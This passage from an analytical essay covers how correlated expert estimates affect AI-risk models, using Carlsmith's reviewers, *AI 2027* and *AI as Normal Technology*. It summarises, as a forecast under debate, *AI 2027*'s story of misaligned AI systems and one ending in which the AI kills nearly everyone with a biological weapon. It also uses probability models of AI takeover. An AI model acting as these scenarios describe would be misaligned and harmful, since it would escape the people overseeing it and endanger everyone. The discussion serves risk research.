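The resulting rank correlation is within 0.02 of ρ. After repeating these steps thousands of times, the analyst runs the model on every draw to get the average risk and the spread around it. To find out which parameter matters, she can sort the draws as Gal and Benedict do. The computing is manageable, since health economists already have tools for it, such as the algorithm in *An Algorithm to Generate Correlated Input-Parameters* (Neine and Curran, 2020).

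Few people could state the correlation between takeoff speed and government failure, but an interviewer can infer it from an easier question: if takeoff speed turned out to be at the 90th percentile of your range, at what percentile of your range for government failure would you then put your middle estimate? An answer of "the 70th" implies a correlation (ρ) of about 0.4, and "the 50th" implies zero.

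The answers have to be consistent with one another. If takeoff speed has a correlation of 0.9 with both alignment difficulty and government failure, then those two must have a correlation of at least 0.62 with each other. Someone who says 0.3 has described a joint distribution that can't exist. Carlsmith's model has 15 pairs, so anyone who answers pair by pair could easily give inconsistent answers.

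Two copulas with the same correlation can also differ in how often extreme values occur together. Naveršnik and Rojnik, in *Handling Input Correlations in Pharmacoeconomic Models*, found that the choice of copula made little difference in published health models, where the strength of the correlation mattered most. The choice may matter more for AI risk, because most of the reviewers' average risk comes from Kokotajlo and Lifland, who gave high values for nearly everything. A copula that makes such combinations rare could give a much lower average.

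### Divide up the uncertainty

Another way to find out which parameter matters is to ask how much of the output's variance each one accounts for. The usual measure is the first-order Sobol index:

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

*Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (Mohammadi, Challenor and Prieur, 2022) explains the first-order index of an input Xᵢ as the expected share of the output variance removed by fixing Xᵢ. If the inputs are independent, the first-order indices add up to at most 1, and interactions make up the rest.

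When inputs are correlated, their indices can add up to more than 1. Suppose Y = X₁ + X₂, where each input has a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.5. The variance of Y is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 3. If X₁ is one unit above its average, we should expect X₂ to be half a unit above its average and Y to be 1.5 units above its average. The variance of E[Y | X₁] is therefore 1.5² = 2.25, and the index for X₁ is 2.25 / 3 = 0.75. The index for X₂ is also 0.75, so the two add up to 1.5.

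Each figure is correct by itself, because learning either input would remove 75% of the variance. The two figures can't be shares of a whole, since both include what the inputs have in common. Analysts often also report a total index, the share of the variance that remains after one learns every other input. Here it is 0.25 for each input, so the total indices add up to 0.5.

Shapley effects always add up to 1. They come from game theory, where Shapley values divide a joint payoff fairly among players. Iooss and Prieur (2017) apply the idea to model inputs in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*. An analyst imagines learning the inputs one after another, notes how much of the variance each one removes, and averages the results over every possible order. In the example, X₁ removes 75% of the variance if learned first and 25% if learned second, so its Shapley effect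 is 0.5, as is X₂'s. Six parameters have 720 possible orders, which is few enough to compute for a model as simple as Carlsmith's.

Shapley effects can give credit to an input that the model doesn't use. Suppose a model of misalignment depends only on alignment difficulty, and misuse potential has a correlation of r with it. Learning misuse potential removes r² of the variance if it is learned first, and none if alignment difficulty is already known. Shapley effects average the two orders, so misuse potential gets r²/2 of the credit. That is 12.5% if r is 0.5 and 40.5% if r is 0.9, even though changing misuse potential would not affect the model's output.

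This is a fault if the funder is paying to reduce a risk, because the 40.5% could lead her to spend money on something that has no effect. It need not be a fault if she is paying for research, because she can learn something about alignment difficulty from misuse potential, at least if the correlation reflects a link between the facts. She can detect the problem from the Sobol indices, since misuse potential would have a first-order index of r² and a total index of zero. Iooss and Prieur note that this combination means an input matters only through its correlation with other inputs. *Analytic sensitivity analysis for models with correlated input variables*, a 2017 paper that uses a model of HIV as an example, makes the same distinction by splitting each input's contribution into parts due to the input alone, to interactions and to correlations.

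All of these measures also depend on the scale of the output. If an analyst measures risk in percentage points, Kokotajlo and Lifland account for most of the variance among Carlsmith's reviewers. Thorstad accounts for most of it on a log scale, because his total is nearly 20,000 times lower than anyone else's.

### Find the estimate that could change the decision

A parameter can account for most of the variance even if none of its plausible values would change which grant comes first. Awotwe, Paulden and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic One-Way Sensitivity Analysis*, therefore rank parameters by the expected value of perfect information about each one, which is how much better a decision would turn out, on average, if the decision-maker learned the parameter's true value first. In their comparison of two breast cancer tests, only one of three parameters mattered to the decision when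 they valued a unit of health at £20,000, but all three mattered at £30,000.

Suppose a grant for alignment research is worth 10 units if alignment is hard and 2 if it is easy, while a grant for biosecurity is worth 4 either way. If the two cases are equally likely, the alignment grant is worth 6 on average, so the funder chooses it. If she could first find out how hard alignment is, she would choose alignment research if it is hard and biosecurity if it is easy, which is worth (10 + 4) / 2 = 7 on average. Finding out would be worth 1 unit.

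Suppose she can only find out whether governments are competent, which doesn't directly affect the value of either grant. If competence is unrelated to alignment difficulty, this information is worthless. But suppose competent and incompetent governments are equally likely, and the chance of hard alignment is 80% if they are incompetent and 20% if they are competent. Learning that governments are competent would then lower the alignment grant's value to 3.6, and she would switch to biosecurity. On average, her decision would be worth 6.2 with the information and 6 without it, so the information is worth 0.2.

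The correlation changed what was worth finding out, but not her first choice. Naveršnik and Rojnik saw the same thing in health models, where adding correlation usually left the best decision unchanged but significantly changed the value of further information. A funder with a research budget may therefore have more reason to care about correlation than one who only needs to choose a risk to work on today.

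### Write down why estimates are linked

A Bayesian network can represent why two estimates move together, which a correlation coefficient can't. An analyst draws an arrow to each quantity from whatever directly influences it, and gives the quantity's probabilities for each combination of influences. Nanda suggested giving warning shots their own variable, and a small network could start with that one. Suppose a warning shot has a 50% chance of happening, and the two failures below are independent once we know whether it happened.

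| | If there is a warning shot | If there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment fails | 30% | 60% |
| States fail | 30% | 70% |
| Both fail | 9% | 42% |

The chance that both fail is 25.5%, the average of 9% and 42%. If the analyst lowers the chance of a warning shot to 20%, each failure becomes more likely, and the chance of both rises to 35.4%. She changes one number, as in one-at-a-time analysis, but every estimate that depends on it changes too.

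She can also distinguish the effect of learning something from the effect of acting on it. Learning that states have failed makes an earlier warning shot less likely, which raises the probability that alignment fails from 45% to 51%. Paying to make governments more competent leaves that probability at 45%, because no arrow runs from states to alignment. Neither conditional one-way analysis nor Shapley effects can make this distinction unless the analyst adds information about causes.

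The numbers in the network may be easier to judge than correlations. In this example, a warning shot halves the chance that alignment fails, which sounds like a strong link, but the correlation between the two failures is only about 0.12. Someone asked to estimate the correlation directly might well guess a much higher number.

An analyst using a network can still end up changing one number at a time. *The YODO algorithm* (2023) covers one-way analysis for networks, in which raising one probability lowers the alternatives in proportion so that the total stays at 100%. If slow, medium and fast takeoff have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, raising fast takeoff to 40% lowers the other two to 37.5% and 22.5%. The analyst has to change any related numbers in other parts of the network separately.

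The Forecasting Research Institute tried to collect such links from people in its study of conditional trees, which are simplified Bayesian networks that branch on the answers to forecasting questions. It interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and produced 75 questions. For each branch, a forecaster has to estimate how likely an event is and how likely the final risk would be if the event did or didn't happen. Her estimates must be consistent. If she gives the final risk a 10% chance, and thinks an event with a 20% chance would raise it to 30%, she should lower it to 5% if the event doesn't happen, because 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%.

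One person gives all the numbers in a tree, so the numbers describe how she thinks events in the world depend on one another. But five yes-or-no questions have 32 combinations of answers, and 75 have more than 10²², so nobody could fill in a tree that included all 75 questions. Knowing how much each question matters separately isn't enough to work out how much they matter together, since the answers to two questions may give much the same information. The institute's earlier project with 11 people on each side had this problem too, as its organisers did not know how correlated their questions were.

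The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project took a broader approach, mapping the main disputed hypotheses about catastrophic risk from AI, and the relations between them, in Analytica, a program for building models out of linked boxes. A map like this helps people find the step where they disagree. But an arrow from takeoff speed to government response doesn't show how strong the link is, and two people who accept the same arrows can fill in very different numbers.

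### Test a range of correlations

All these methods need information about how the parameters are correlated, and nobody has well-supported values for AI risk. Health economists can often estimate these correlations. Oguz and Roiz, for example, fitted copulas to the data behind a health model in *Incorporating Dependence Between Model Parameters in Uncertainty Analyses*. Researchers can't do the same for AI takeoff because there are no past cases to supply the data. They can only measure how estimates correlate across forecasters, which may not reflect links between the facts.

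The practical approach is to try several values for the correlation and see whether the conclusion changes. In *Economic Evaluation Results Are Substantially Affected by Parameter Input Correlation*, Barker, Fewster and colleagues ran a hypothetical health model with no correlation, partial correlation and perfect correlation. The main cost-effectiveness result was similar each time, but in every scenario they tried, the decision looked most certain with no correlation and least certain with perfect correlation.

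The main result also changes in Carlsmith's model, because the model multiplies the probabilities of its premises. An analyst can run a similar test by rearranging the reviewers' answers without changing any of them.

| How the answers go together | Average risk |
|---|---|
| No correlation: every answer to one premise is equally likely to go with any answer to another | 5.6% |
| As the reviewers gave them | 10.6% |
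| Perfect rank correlation: the highest answers to all six premises go together, then the second highest, and so on | 16.2% |

If a funder would make the same grants at 5.6% and 16.2%, she probably doesn't need to test further. The figure could still be above 16.2%, since the reviewers' individual estimates may be wrong, and negative correlations would put it below 5.6%. Lifland and Greenblatt gave reasons for opposite signs of the correlation between takeoff speed and alignment difficulty, so a test of that pair should include negative values.

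Testing every combination of correlations soon becomes unmanageable. Four beliefs form six pairs, and trying three correlation values for each pair gives 729 combinations, some of them impossible. An analyst can simplify this by assuming that one hidden factor, such as general pessimism, affects every belief. She then chooses only how strongly it affects each one, and the correlations are always consistent. But the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's model don't fit a single scale of pessimism. To represent them, she would need a second factor or a few complete sets of beliefs that she builds by hand.

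The analyst can also work backwards from the decision. Suppose a funder would move money to alignment research if the average risk were above 8%. The analyst keeps each reviewer's answers together in some draws and mixes different reviewers' answers in the rest. If she keeps them together in half the draws, every correlation is half as strong as among the reviewers, and the average risk is 8.1%. The funder then only needs to judge whether at least half of the correlation in the reviewers' answers reflects something real, and doesn't need an exact value for each of 15 correlations.

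## How are worldview bundles built, and where do they fail?

An analyst who can't estimate 15 separate correlations may prefer to test a few complete bundles. She can copy one person's answers, average the answers of similar people, combine different levels of a few uncertain factors, or work out which values a written scenario implies. Whichever method she chooses, she has to judge which combinations are believable, and people disagree about that too.

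### One person's answers

The simplest bundle is a real person's full set of answers, such as any row in the table of Carlsmith's reviewers. The analyst knows that somebody holds the combination, and she can ask him to explain it. She should also ask for his overall estimate, because his separate answers may not cover all the risk he sees. Kokotajlo's six values, for example, leave out about a third of it.

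Most people never give a full set. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, had to invent theirs, because they knew of no expert estimates for the four probabilities in their model. (P(doom) is slang for the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similar catastrophe.) The four are:

- p₁: transformative AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than humans, arrives within a chosen period
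- p₂: if it arrives, it takes over the most important decisions
- p₃: if it takes over, its goals are misaligned from the start
- p₄: if its goals are aligned at first, it fails to correct them when circumstances change

A catastrophe can then happen through early or late misalignment:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Four of their nine invented sets are below. The last column follows from p₃ and p₄ alone.

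| Growiec and Prettner's name for the set | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | p(doom) | Risk if AI does take over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radically Agnostic | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 19% | 75% |
| Machines of Loving Grace | 100% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 65% |
| Grok Will Know Better | 100% | 80% | 10% | 10% | 15% | 19% |
| Nothing Ever Changes | 20% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.38% | 19% |

The first two sets have almost the same total, but learning that transformative AI had arrived would double the first total to 37.5% and leave the second unchanged. The last two sets include the same estimate of how dangerous a takeover would be, but their totals differ by a factor of 40. A person's p(doom) is therefore very weak evidence of what is in her bundle.

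Growiec and Prettner chose each set of four values so that its total roughly matched an estimate from a well-known person or group, and they warn readers not to attribute the values to that person or group. Many other sets would have matched equally well. The table helps show how the model behaves, but it isn't evidence that anyone holds these combinations. It also covers only AI takeover, so a funder couldn't use it to compare misalignment with misuse.

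### Groups of similar people

With a few hundred complete sets of answers, an analyst can use an algorithm to form the groups. K-means, a common choice, starts with a chosen number of provisional averages. It assigns each respondent to the nearest average, recalculates the averages, and repeats until nobody changes group. Field's two clusters can't serve as bundles of this kind because he grouped statements rather than people.

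Asking for two groups among Carlsmith and his nine reviewers gives this stable result:

| Average value for each premise | Worried group | Less worried group |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible by 2070 | 74% | 50% |
| 2. Incentives | 69% | 68% |
| 3. Alignment hard | 73% | 29% |
| 4. Costly failures | 67% | 50% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 76% | 28% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 90% | 80% |
| Product of the averages | 17.1% | 1.1% |

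The worried group is the five people who gave the highest values for hard alignment. One of them, Anonymous 1, gave only 10% for costly failures, but the group's average is 67%. The members' own totals run from 2.3% to 43.5%, so the bundle describes several of them poorly. K-means also returns as many groups as the analyst requests, even if the respondents form no natural groups, and ten people are far too few to check whether they do.

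### Combining uncertain factors

Another approach is to pick a few factors, give each one two or three levels, and treat every combination as a possible bundle. The climate scenarios that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published in 2000 are a well-known example. People usually draw the scenarios' four storylines on two axes, one running from economic to environmental priorities and the other from global to regional development.

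Some combinations may not make sense. Cross-impact balance analysis, which Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle introduced in 2006, is a systematic way to look for these. For each pair of factors, experts score how strongly each level of one favours or discourages each level of the other, typically from −3 to +3. To test a complete combination, the analyst adds up the scores that each level of a factor receives from the other factors. The combination is consistent if every factor is at its highest-scoring level.

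Schweizer and Kriegler applied this test to the climate scenarios in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios* (2012). They found that the four storylines varied widely in consistency and that the set under-represented one kind of highly carbon-intensive development. The test therefore helped them identify a missing scenario as well as question the existing ones.

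A small version for AI could have three factors. Alignment is hard or easy, takeoff is slow or fast, and governments react in time or late. Suppose the analyst scores the links as follows:

- Slow takeoff favours a timely reaction, and fast takeoff favours a late one, with strength 2.
- A timely reaction favours slow takeoff, and a late one favours fast takeoff, with strength 1.
- Hard alignment favours slow takeoff, and easy alignment favours fast takeoff, with strength 2. This is Lifland's argument about low returns to research.

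Only two of the eight combinations pass: hard alignment with slow takeoff and timely governments, and easy alignment with fast takeoff and late governments. The pessimist's usual bundle of hard alignment, fast takeoff and late governments fails because hard alignment favours slow takeoff more strongly than late governments favour fast takeoff.

If the analyst instead accepts Greenblatt's reason for the opposite link, which is that intelligence might have a simple core, she reverses the third score. The pessimist's and optimist's bundles now pass, and the two that passed before fail. She can't use the test to decide which bundles to keep while the direction of that link is in dispute.

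The test also discards combinations that are unlikely but not contradictory. Slow takeoff with late governments fails under either version, yet governments can react late to a slow problem, as they have with climate change. It is therefore better to use the scores to prompt someone to explain how a failing combination could happen than to delete every combination that fails.

### Starting from the failure of a plan

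If the factors feed into a numerical model, the analyst can choose bundles after seeing the results. In scenario discovery, which Bryant and Lempert describe in *Thinking inside the box* (2010), she runs the model on many combinations of factors and marks those in which a policy fails. An algorithm then searches for a simple rule, such as a range for each of two or three parameters, that covers most of the failures and few other cases.

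Suppose a funder's plan is adequate as long as the risk in Carlsmith's model stays below 10%. An analyst keeps Carlsmith's values for premises 1, 2 and 6, and tries 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% for each of premises 3, 4 and 5. That makes 125 combinations, and the plan fails in 26 of them.

A good rule for finding the failures is "premises 3, 4 and 5 are all at least 50%". Of the 27 combinations that fit this rule, 23 are failures, so its density is 85%. There are 26 failures in total, so its coverage is 23/26, or 88%. The other three failures have one of these premises at 30% and the other two at 90%.

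This gives the funder a bundle that matters to her decision, in which alignment is hard, failures are damaging, and nobody corrects them in time. Four of the ten people in the reviewers' table fit it. One of them, Nanda, still has a total of only 9% because he gave a lower value for incentives, which this exercise held fixed.

The plan fails at 26 of the 125 grid points, but this 21% isn't its chance of failing, because the analyst chose the grid and gave every point equal weight. Someone still has to judge how likely the dangerous region is.

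### Two pictures of the future

An author can start by writing out how the future might go, rather than with numbers, and let an analyst infer the parameter values. The two best-known recent attempts appeared within two weeks of each other in April 2025. *AI 2027* is a detailed story by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *AI as Normal Technology* is an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think AI will affect society much as electricity or the internet did.

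Lifland summarized the story in an interview with Filan (2026), *50 – Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. AI systems come close to fully automating coding in early 2027, and China steals the leading American company's model. The company's AI systems then improve themselves until, about a year after automating coding, they far surpass humans at every cognitive task. Staff notice signs that the systems are misaligned, and a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, the company keeps racing, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company pauses briefly, switches to a safer design, and succeeds.

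Narayanan and Kapoor restated their view in a September 2025 guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They argue that AI causes benefits and harm when people deploy it, which gives individuals, companies and governments many chances to shape the result. They also argue that the effects will be gradual even if the technology improves quickly, because organisations take a long time to change how they work.

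| Belief | *AI 2027* | *AI as Normal Technology* |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment difficulty | Hard, especially in a race. A delay of a few months is enough in the better ending, but with luck | Unsolved, but people can control AI systems without solving it |
| Takeoff speed | About a year from automated coding to superintelligence | No fast takeoff |
| State competence | The US government gets involved, but competition with China leaves little room to slow down | Institutions are often slow to change, but they can adapt and build resilience |
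| Misuse potential | A minor theme. An AI, not a person, uses the biological weapon | Depends on how people deploy AI and on the defences around it |

The last row involves the most guesswork because neither picture includes a probability for large-scale misuse. An analyst who made one up would be doing what Growiec and Prettner did.

The two teams have since found that they agree on more than their titles suggest. In November 2025 they published a joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agree that AI is a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning systems that can do virtually everything top humans can, but faster and more cheaply. They also agree that strong AGI within the next decade would be far from normal, that alignment is unsolved, and that nobody should rely on it as the last line of defence. Some of them had spent two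 days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none. This fits the earlier evidence that the most and least worried forecasters make similar short-run predictions.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about the approach to strong AGI and what happens after it. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will accelerate dramatically once AI automates AI research, and that other methods of control will fail as systems become superhuman. Narayanan and Kapoor think that building strong AGI would require a long process of learning from the real world, which would limit its pace. An analyst who built a bundle from each view should give the two bundles similar values for next year and very different values for what happens if AI automates research.

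### Detail makes a story seem more likely

In *Extensional versus intuitive reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The second group's average estimate was about three times as high, although both events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy. The invasion makes the scenario more convincing because it supplies a reason for the break in relations.

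*AI 2027* includes a theft, a leaked memo, a committee vote and a treaty. Each added detail makes the whole story less likely, as extra steps do in the multiple-stage fallacy. Lifland accepts this. He told Filan that the team made itself choose specific goals for the misaligned AI, though it gave those goals a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. He thinks detailed hypotheses are valuable even when unlikely, because other people can say where they disagree.

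He also pointed out that a story built by choosing the most likely event at every step would be too uneventful. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, the story would leave it out every month, even though the chance that it happens at least once in three years is 67%.

Writing a story out can also expose an inconsistency that someone would miss if they only entered "alignment: hard" and "states: competent" in a spreadsheet. The team tried for a while to write an ending in which countries slowed down for much longer than a few months and so had time to solve alignment properly, but they couldn't find political assumptions they found realistic.

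The best defence against the conjunction fallacy is to use the story only to set the bundle's parameters. The analyst should then assign the bundle the combined probability of all futures with roughly those values, most of which don't include story details such as the leaked memo. A reader who found the story gripping may still give the bundle too much weight.

### Mixed positions

Four beliefs with two levels each make 16 combinations, so a test that uses only *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* leaves out at least 14. One omitted combination is hard alignment with slow takeoff and competent states. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's model may hold something like it, and it passed the consistency test based on Lifland's argument.

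Narayanan and Kapoor warn that anyone who mixes their picture with *AI 2027* may end up with an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". The warning is fair for some mixtures, but they also write that their economic arguments barely overlap with their safety arguments, so a person can coherently accept one set without the other. For example, someone might agree that companies will adopt AI slowly and still doubt that anyone can control a misaligned system.

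Adding a mixed bundle makes sense when real people hold the views in it or when it would change which grant comes first. Each added bundle makes the results harder to read, and including all 16 returns the analyst to testing every combination.

### Disagreement within a bundle

A bundle with one value for each parameter makes its holders look more certain and more united than they are. In the joint statement, Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median years for strong AGI. A safety programme ready at the end of 2031 would be too late if AGI arrived in Kokotajlo's median year, but in time if it arrived in Larsen's or Lifland's. A single "*AI 2027* worldview" would hide this disagreement, which matters to the grant.

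Written scenarios also go out of date. Lifland told Filan that moving the story's events to 2028 or 2029, or changing the speed of takeoff, would have taken so much work that the team made few such changes. Corrections to one of the team's forecasting models have since moved Lifland's median date for a "superhuman coder", an AI that outperforms the best company engineers at coding tasks, from August 2027 to November 2029. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the original models, puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than they did. An analyst who still takes dates from the story is testing a view that the team has revised.

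She can fix much of this by giving each bundle a range for every parameter instead of a single value. She also has to decide how the parameters vary together within each bundle, because the first term in the law of total covariance is the average covariance within bundles. This adds back some of the work that bundles were meant to save.

### Camps and weights

Once a bundle has a name, people may take sides for or against it as a whole. Narayanan and Kapoor noticed a surge of interest in their essay after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and some users found it disappointing. They thought this was strange, because they argue that AI's effects will be slow even if its abilities improve rapidly, so one weak release is no reason to believe them. People seemed to be moving from one camp to the other without checking which claims the news concerned. The two camps also disagree about how quickly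 people are adopting AI now, and Narayanan and Kapoor write that each side seems to grow more certain as more evidence comes out.

The joint statement is some evidence that people in different camps can still talk to each other. Its authors were also working together on measures that would help tell the two futures apart. But they chose to cooperate, and their readers may be more partisan.

Testing bundles also doesn't remove the need to decide whom to believe. The two groups of reviewers have average total risk estimates of 19.2% and 1.9%. Someone who gives the worried group 20% of the weight gets an overall risk of 5.4%, while someone who gives it 80% gets 15.7%. Two people who couldn't agree on the six parameters probably won't agree on this weight either. But it is a single number that both can see, and they can check whether any weight between their two would change the decision.

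### Views that don't fit the model

Some disagreements concern the form of a model, and changing its parameter values can't represent them. One example comes from the forecasts behind *AI 2027*, which partly extended METR's trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete. Suppose AI can now do tasks that take a person one hour, and this length doubles in the next six months. If every doubling takes six months, AI will be able to do tasks of 1,024 hours after five years, or about half a year of full-time work. But if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, all the doublings together take

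6 + 5.4 + 4.86 + ... = 6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60 months

The length would therefore become infinite within the same five years. Both curves start with a six-month doubling, so early data may not distinguish them.

In June 2025 a forum user called titotal published a long critique of these forecasts, objecting in part that many different curves fit the past data. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* agreed, but defended giving substantial weight to a curve that speeds up. It argued that an AI much more capable than humans would be better at tasks of any length, so the length of task that AI can handle has to become infinite at some point. It also argued that skills such as planning and noticing mistakes matter more as tasks get longer, and that an AI that has these skills for one long task will have them for others.

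Titotal also objected that people shouldn't base life decisions on a model without strong theoretical or empirical support. The authors answered that the alternative is intuition alone, and that intuition with a model is better. They paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each for finding problems. Titotal wrote a rival story, *Slopworld*, but didn't present it as a forecast.

An analyst can include this disagreement by running both curves and giving each a probability. This method works because both sides accept that the length of tasks is worth forecasting and would recognise the answer. The authors originally put 45% on the curve that speeds up.

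Narayanan and Kapoor reject some of the concepts behind AI forecasts as well as the shape of the curve. They regard superintelligence as incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition, and they think strong AGI is a property of a system and its environment together. They therefore have no sensible number to give an interviewer who asks how likely a superintelligent AI is to be misaligned. The *AI 2027* team has pressed them to describe the world in 2035 or 2045, but Narayanan and Kapoor think such scenarios are meaningful only within that team's worldview.

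The analyst might represent them by putting Carlsmith's first premise at 5% and leaving his other values alone. The total falls to 0.4%, which might seem reasonable for people who aren't very worried. But if a laboratory then builds the systems in the first premise, that value goes to 100% and the total rises twentyfold, to 7.9%. In this model, a technical breakthrough would count heavily against their view, whereas they have written that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of it. They are less worried mainly because of what they expect to happen after people build a system. They concede, though, that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

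Raising the values for later safeguards would be closer to their view but would still leave out disagreements about how to set priorities. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their claims. Four are about AI itself, such as how fast it will spread and whether people can control it without alignment. The other two, which a probability of catastrophe can't express, are that "speculative" risks form a separate category which deserves less priority, and that people shouldn't prepare for risks that are insufficiently immediate.

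To include Narayanan and Kapoor fairly, an analyst would need a second model built on questions they accept, such as how quickly hospitals and armies hand decisions to AI and how often safeguards around a deployed system fail. She could then compare what the two models imply for the same grant without forcing both sides to estimate the same parameters.

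## Does testing whole bundles change which risk comes first?

Testing whole bundles changes the order of two risks only if correlation among the estimates adds more to the lower-ranked risk than to the higher-ranked one, by a margin larger than the gap between them. If correlation adds the same amount to both risks, or multiplies both by the same factor, they stay in the same order.

Suppose an analyst multiplies average estimates and gets 10% for misalignment and 8% for misuse. If keeping each person's answers together doubles both figures, to 20% and 16%, misalignment still comes first. If it instead raises misalignment to 11% and misuse to 14%, misuse comes first, because correlation has added one point to misalignment and six to misuse, which more than closes the original two-point gap.

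A general tendency to give high probabilities can change a ranking because it raises risks with more steps by a larger factor. Someone who doubles every probability makes a one-step risk twice as large and a three-step risk eight times as large. Misalignment models tend to have many steps, so correlated pessimism can move misalignment up the ranking even if the pessimist has no special view about it.

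### An invented example with three risks

All the numbers in this example are invented, and they make the effect easy to see. Three parameters have a baseline of 0.5 and a range from 0.2 to 0.8:

- a is the probability that alignment fails
- f is the probability of a fast takeoff
- n is the probability that states fail to respond

Misalignment causes a catastrophe if all three happen, so its risk is a × f × n. Power concentration requires both AI that obeys the people seizing power and a takeoff fast enough to give them a large lead, so its risk is (1 − a) × f. The risk from misuse stays at 0.22 for now.

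| Run | Misalignment | Misuse | Power concentration | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.125 | 0.22 | 0.25 | Power concentration |
| a = 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.40 | Power concentration |
| a = 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.10 | Misuse |
| f = 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.10 | Misuse |
| f = 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.40 | Power concentration |
| n = 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.25 | Power concentration |
| n = 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.25 | Power concentration |

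Misalignment doesn't come first in any of the six one-at-a-time runs, and it comes last in five. A funder who saw this table would have good reason to think misalignment was her lowest priority, however uncertain she was about each parameter.

Now suppose there are only two worldviews, and she trusts them equally. All three parameters are 0.8 in the worried worldview and 0.2 in the unworried one.

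| | Misalignment | Misuse | Power concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried bundle | 0.512 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Unworried bundle | 0.008 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Average | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The baseline order is now reversed, although each parameter still averages 0.5. Each pair of parameters has a covariance of 0.09, as in the earlier example with two forecasters. Misalignment contains three such pairs, each multiplied by the remaining parameter's average of 0.5, so covariance adds 3 × 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.135 to it. Covariance subtracts 0.09 from power concentration, because people who expect a fast takeoff also expect alignment to fail.

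The extreme values don't cause the reversal. If the funder gave equal weight to all eight combinations of 0.2 and 0.8, the averages would be 0.125 for misalignment and 0.25 for power concentration, the same as at the baseline.

### How much correlation does the reversal need?

The result depends on how much weight the funder gives the worried bundle. If that weight is w, the average risk from misalignment is 0.008 + 0.504w, which exceeds the 0.22 for misuse only if w is more than about 42%. At 40%, misuse is still first. Below about 30%, misalignment falls back to last place, even though the funder is testing whole bundles.

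The example also assumes that beliefs are perfectly correlated, and real beliefs aren't. To represent weaker correlation, the analyst can use one of the two bundles in some draws and pick each value independently in the rest.

| Correlation between each pair | Misalignment | Misuse | Power concentration | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.22 | 0.25 | Power concentration |
| 0.2 | 0.152 | 0.22 | 0.232 | Power concentration |
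| 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.22 | 0.205 | Misuse |
| 0.8 | 0.233 | 0.22 | 0.178 | Misalignment |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.16 | Misalignment |

Power concentration loses first place at a correlation of about 0.33, but misalignment doesn't take it until about 0.70. The larger of Field's two reported coefficients was 0.33. Among Carlsmith's reviewers, the correlation between hard alignment and disempowerment was 0.91, but most other pairs had much weaker correlations. Neither group answered questions about exactly these three parameters. Still, a correlation above 0.70 for every pair seems unlikely.

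Which risk comes first also depends on how far apart the worldviews' estimates are. If the worldviews set the parameters at 0.7 and 0.3, misuse still comes first even with perfect correlation, at 0.22 against 0.21 for power concentration and 0.185 for misalignment.

### When misuse belongs to the bundle too

Holding misuse at 0.22 was convenient but hard to defend, because people who disagree about AI and governments will probably disagree about misuse too. Suppose misuse also has two steps: AI puts weapons of mass destruction within many people's reach, with probability m, and states fail to respond, with probability n. If m is 0.5, a misuse risk of 0.88 × m × n is still 0.22 at the baseline.

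| How m goes with the other beliefs | Misuse in the worried bundle | Misuse in the unworried bundle | Average misuse | Order of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m is 0.8 for the worried and 0.2 for the unworried | 0.563 | 0.035 | 0.30 | Misuse, misalignment, power concentration |
| m is 0.5 for both | 0.352 | 0.088 | 0.22 | Misalignment, misuse, power concentration |
| m is 0.2 for the worried and 0.8 for the unworried | 0.141 | 0.141 | 0.14 | Misalignment, power concentration, misuse |

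In the top row, misuse is ahead of misalignment in both bundles, so no weighting puts misalignment first. In the middle row, misalignment still comes first at equal weights, but the worried bundle now needs only slightly more than a third of the weight for that to happen, because misuse is also small in the bundle where misalignment is small.

The surveys described earlier didn't measure this correlation, so a funder who wants to compare misuse with misalignment can't tell which row is closest to the truth. She could be confident that she should test whole bundles and still not know which risk comes first.

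### Does controllable AI make power concentration more likely?

The other important assumption is the (1 − a) in the formula for power concentration. It means that successful alignment raises the risk of power concentration, so the worried bundle doesn't raise that risk along with the risk of misalignment.

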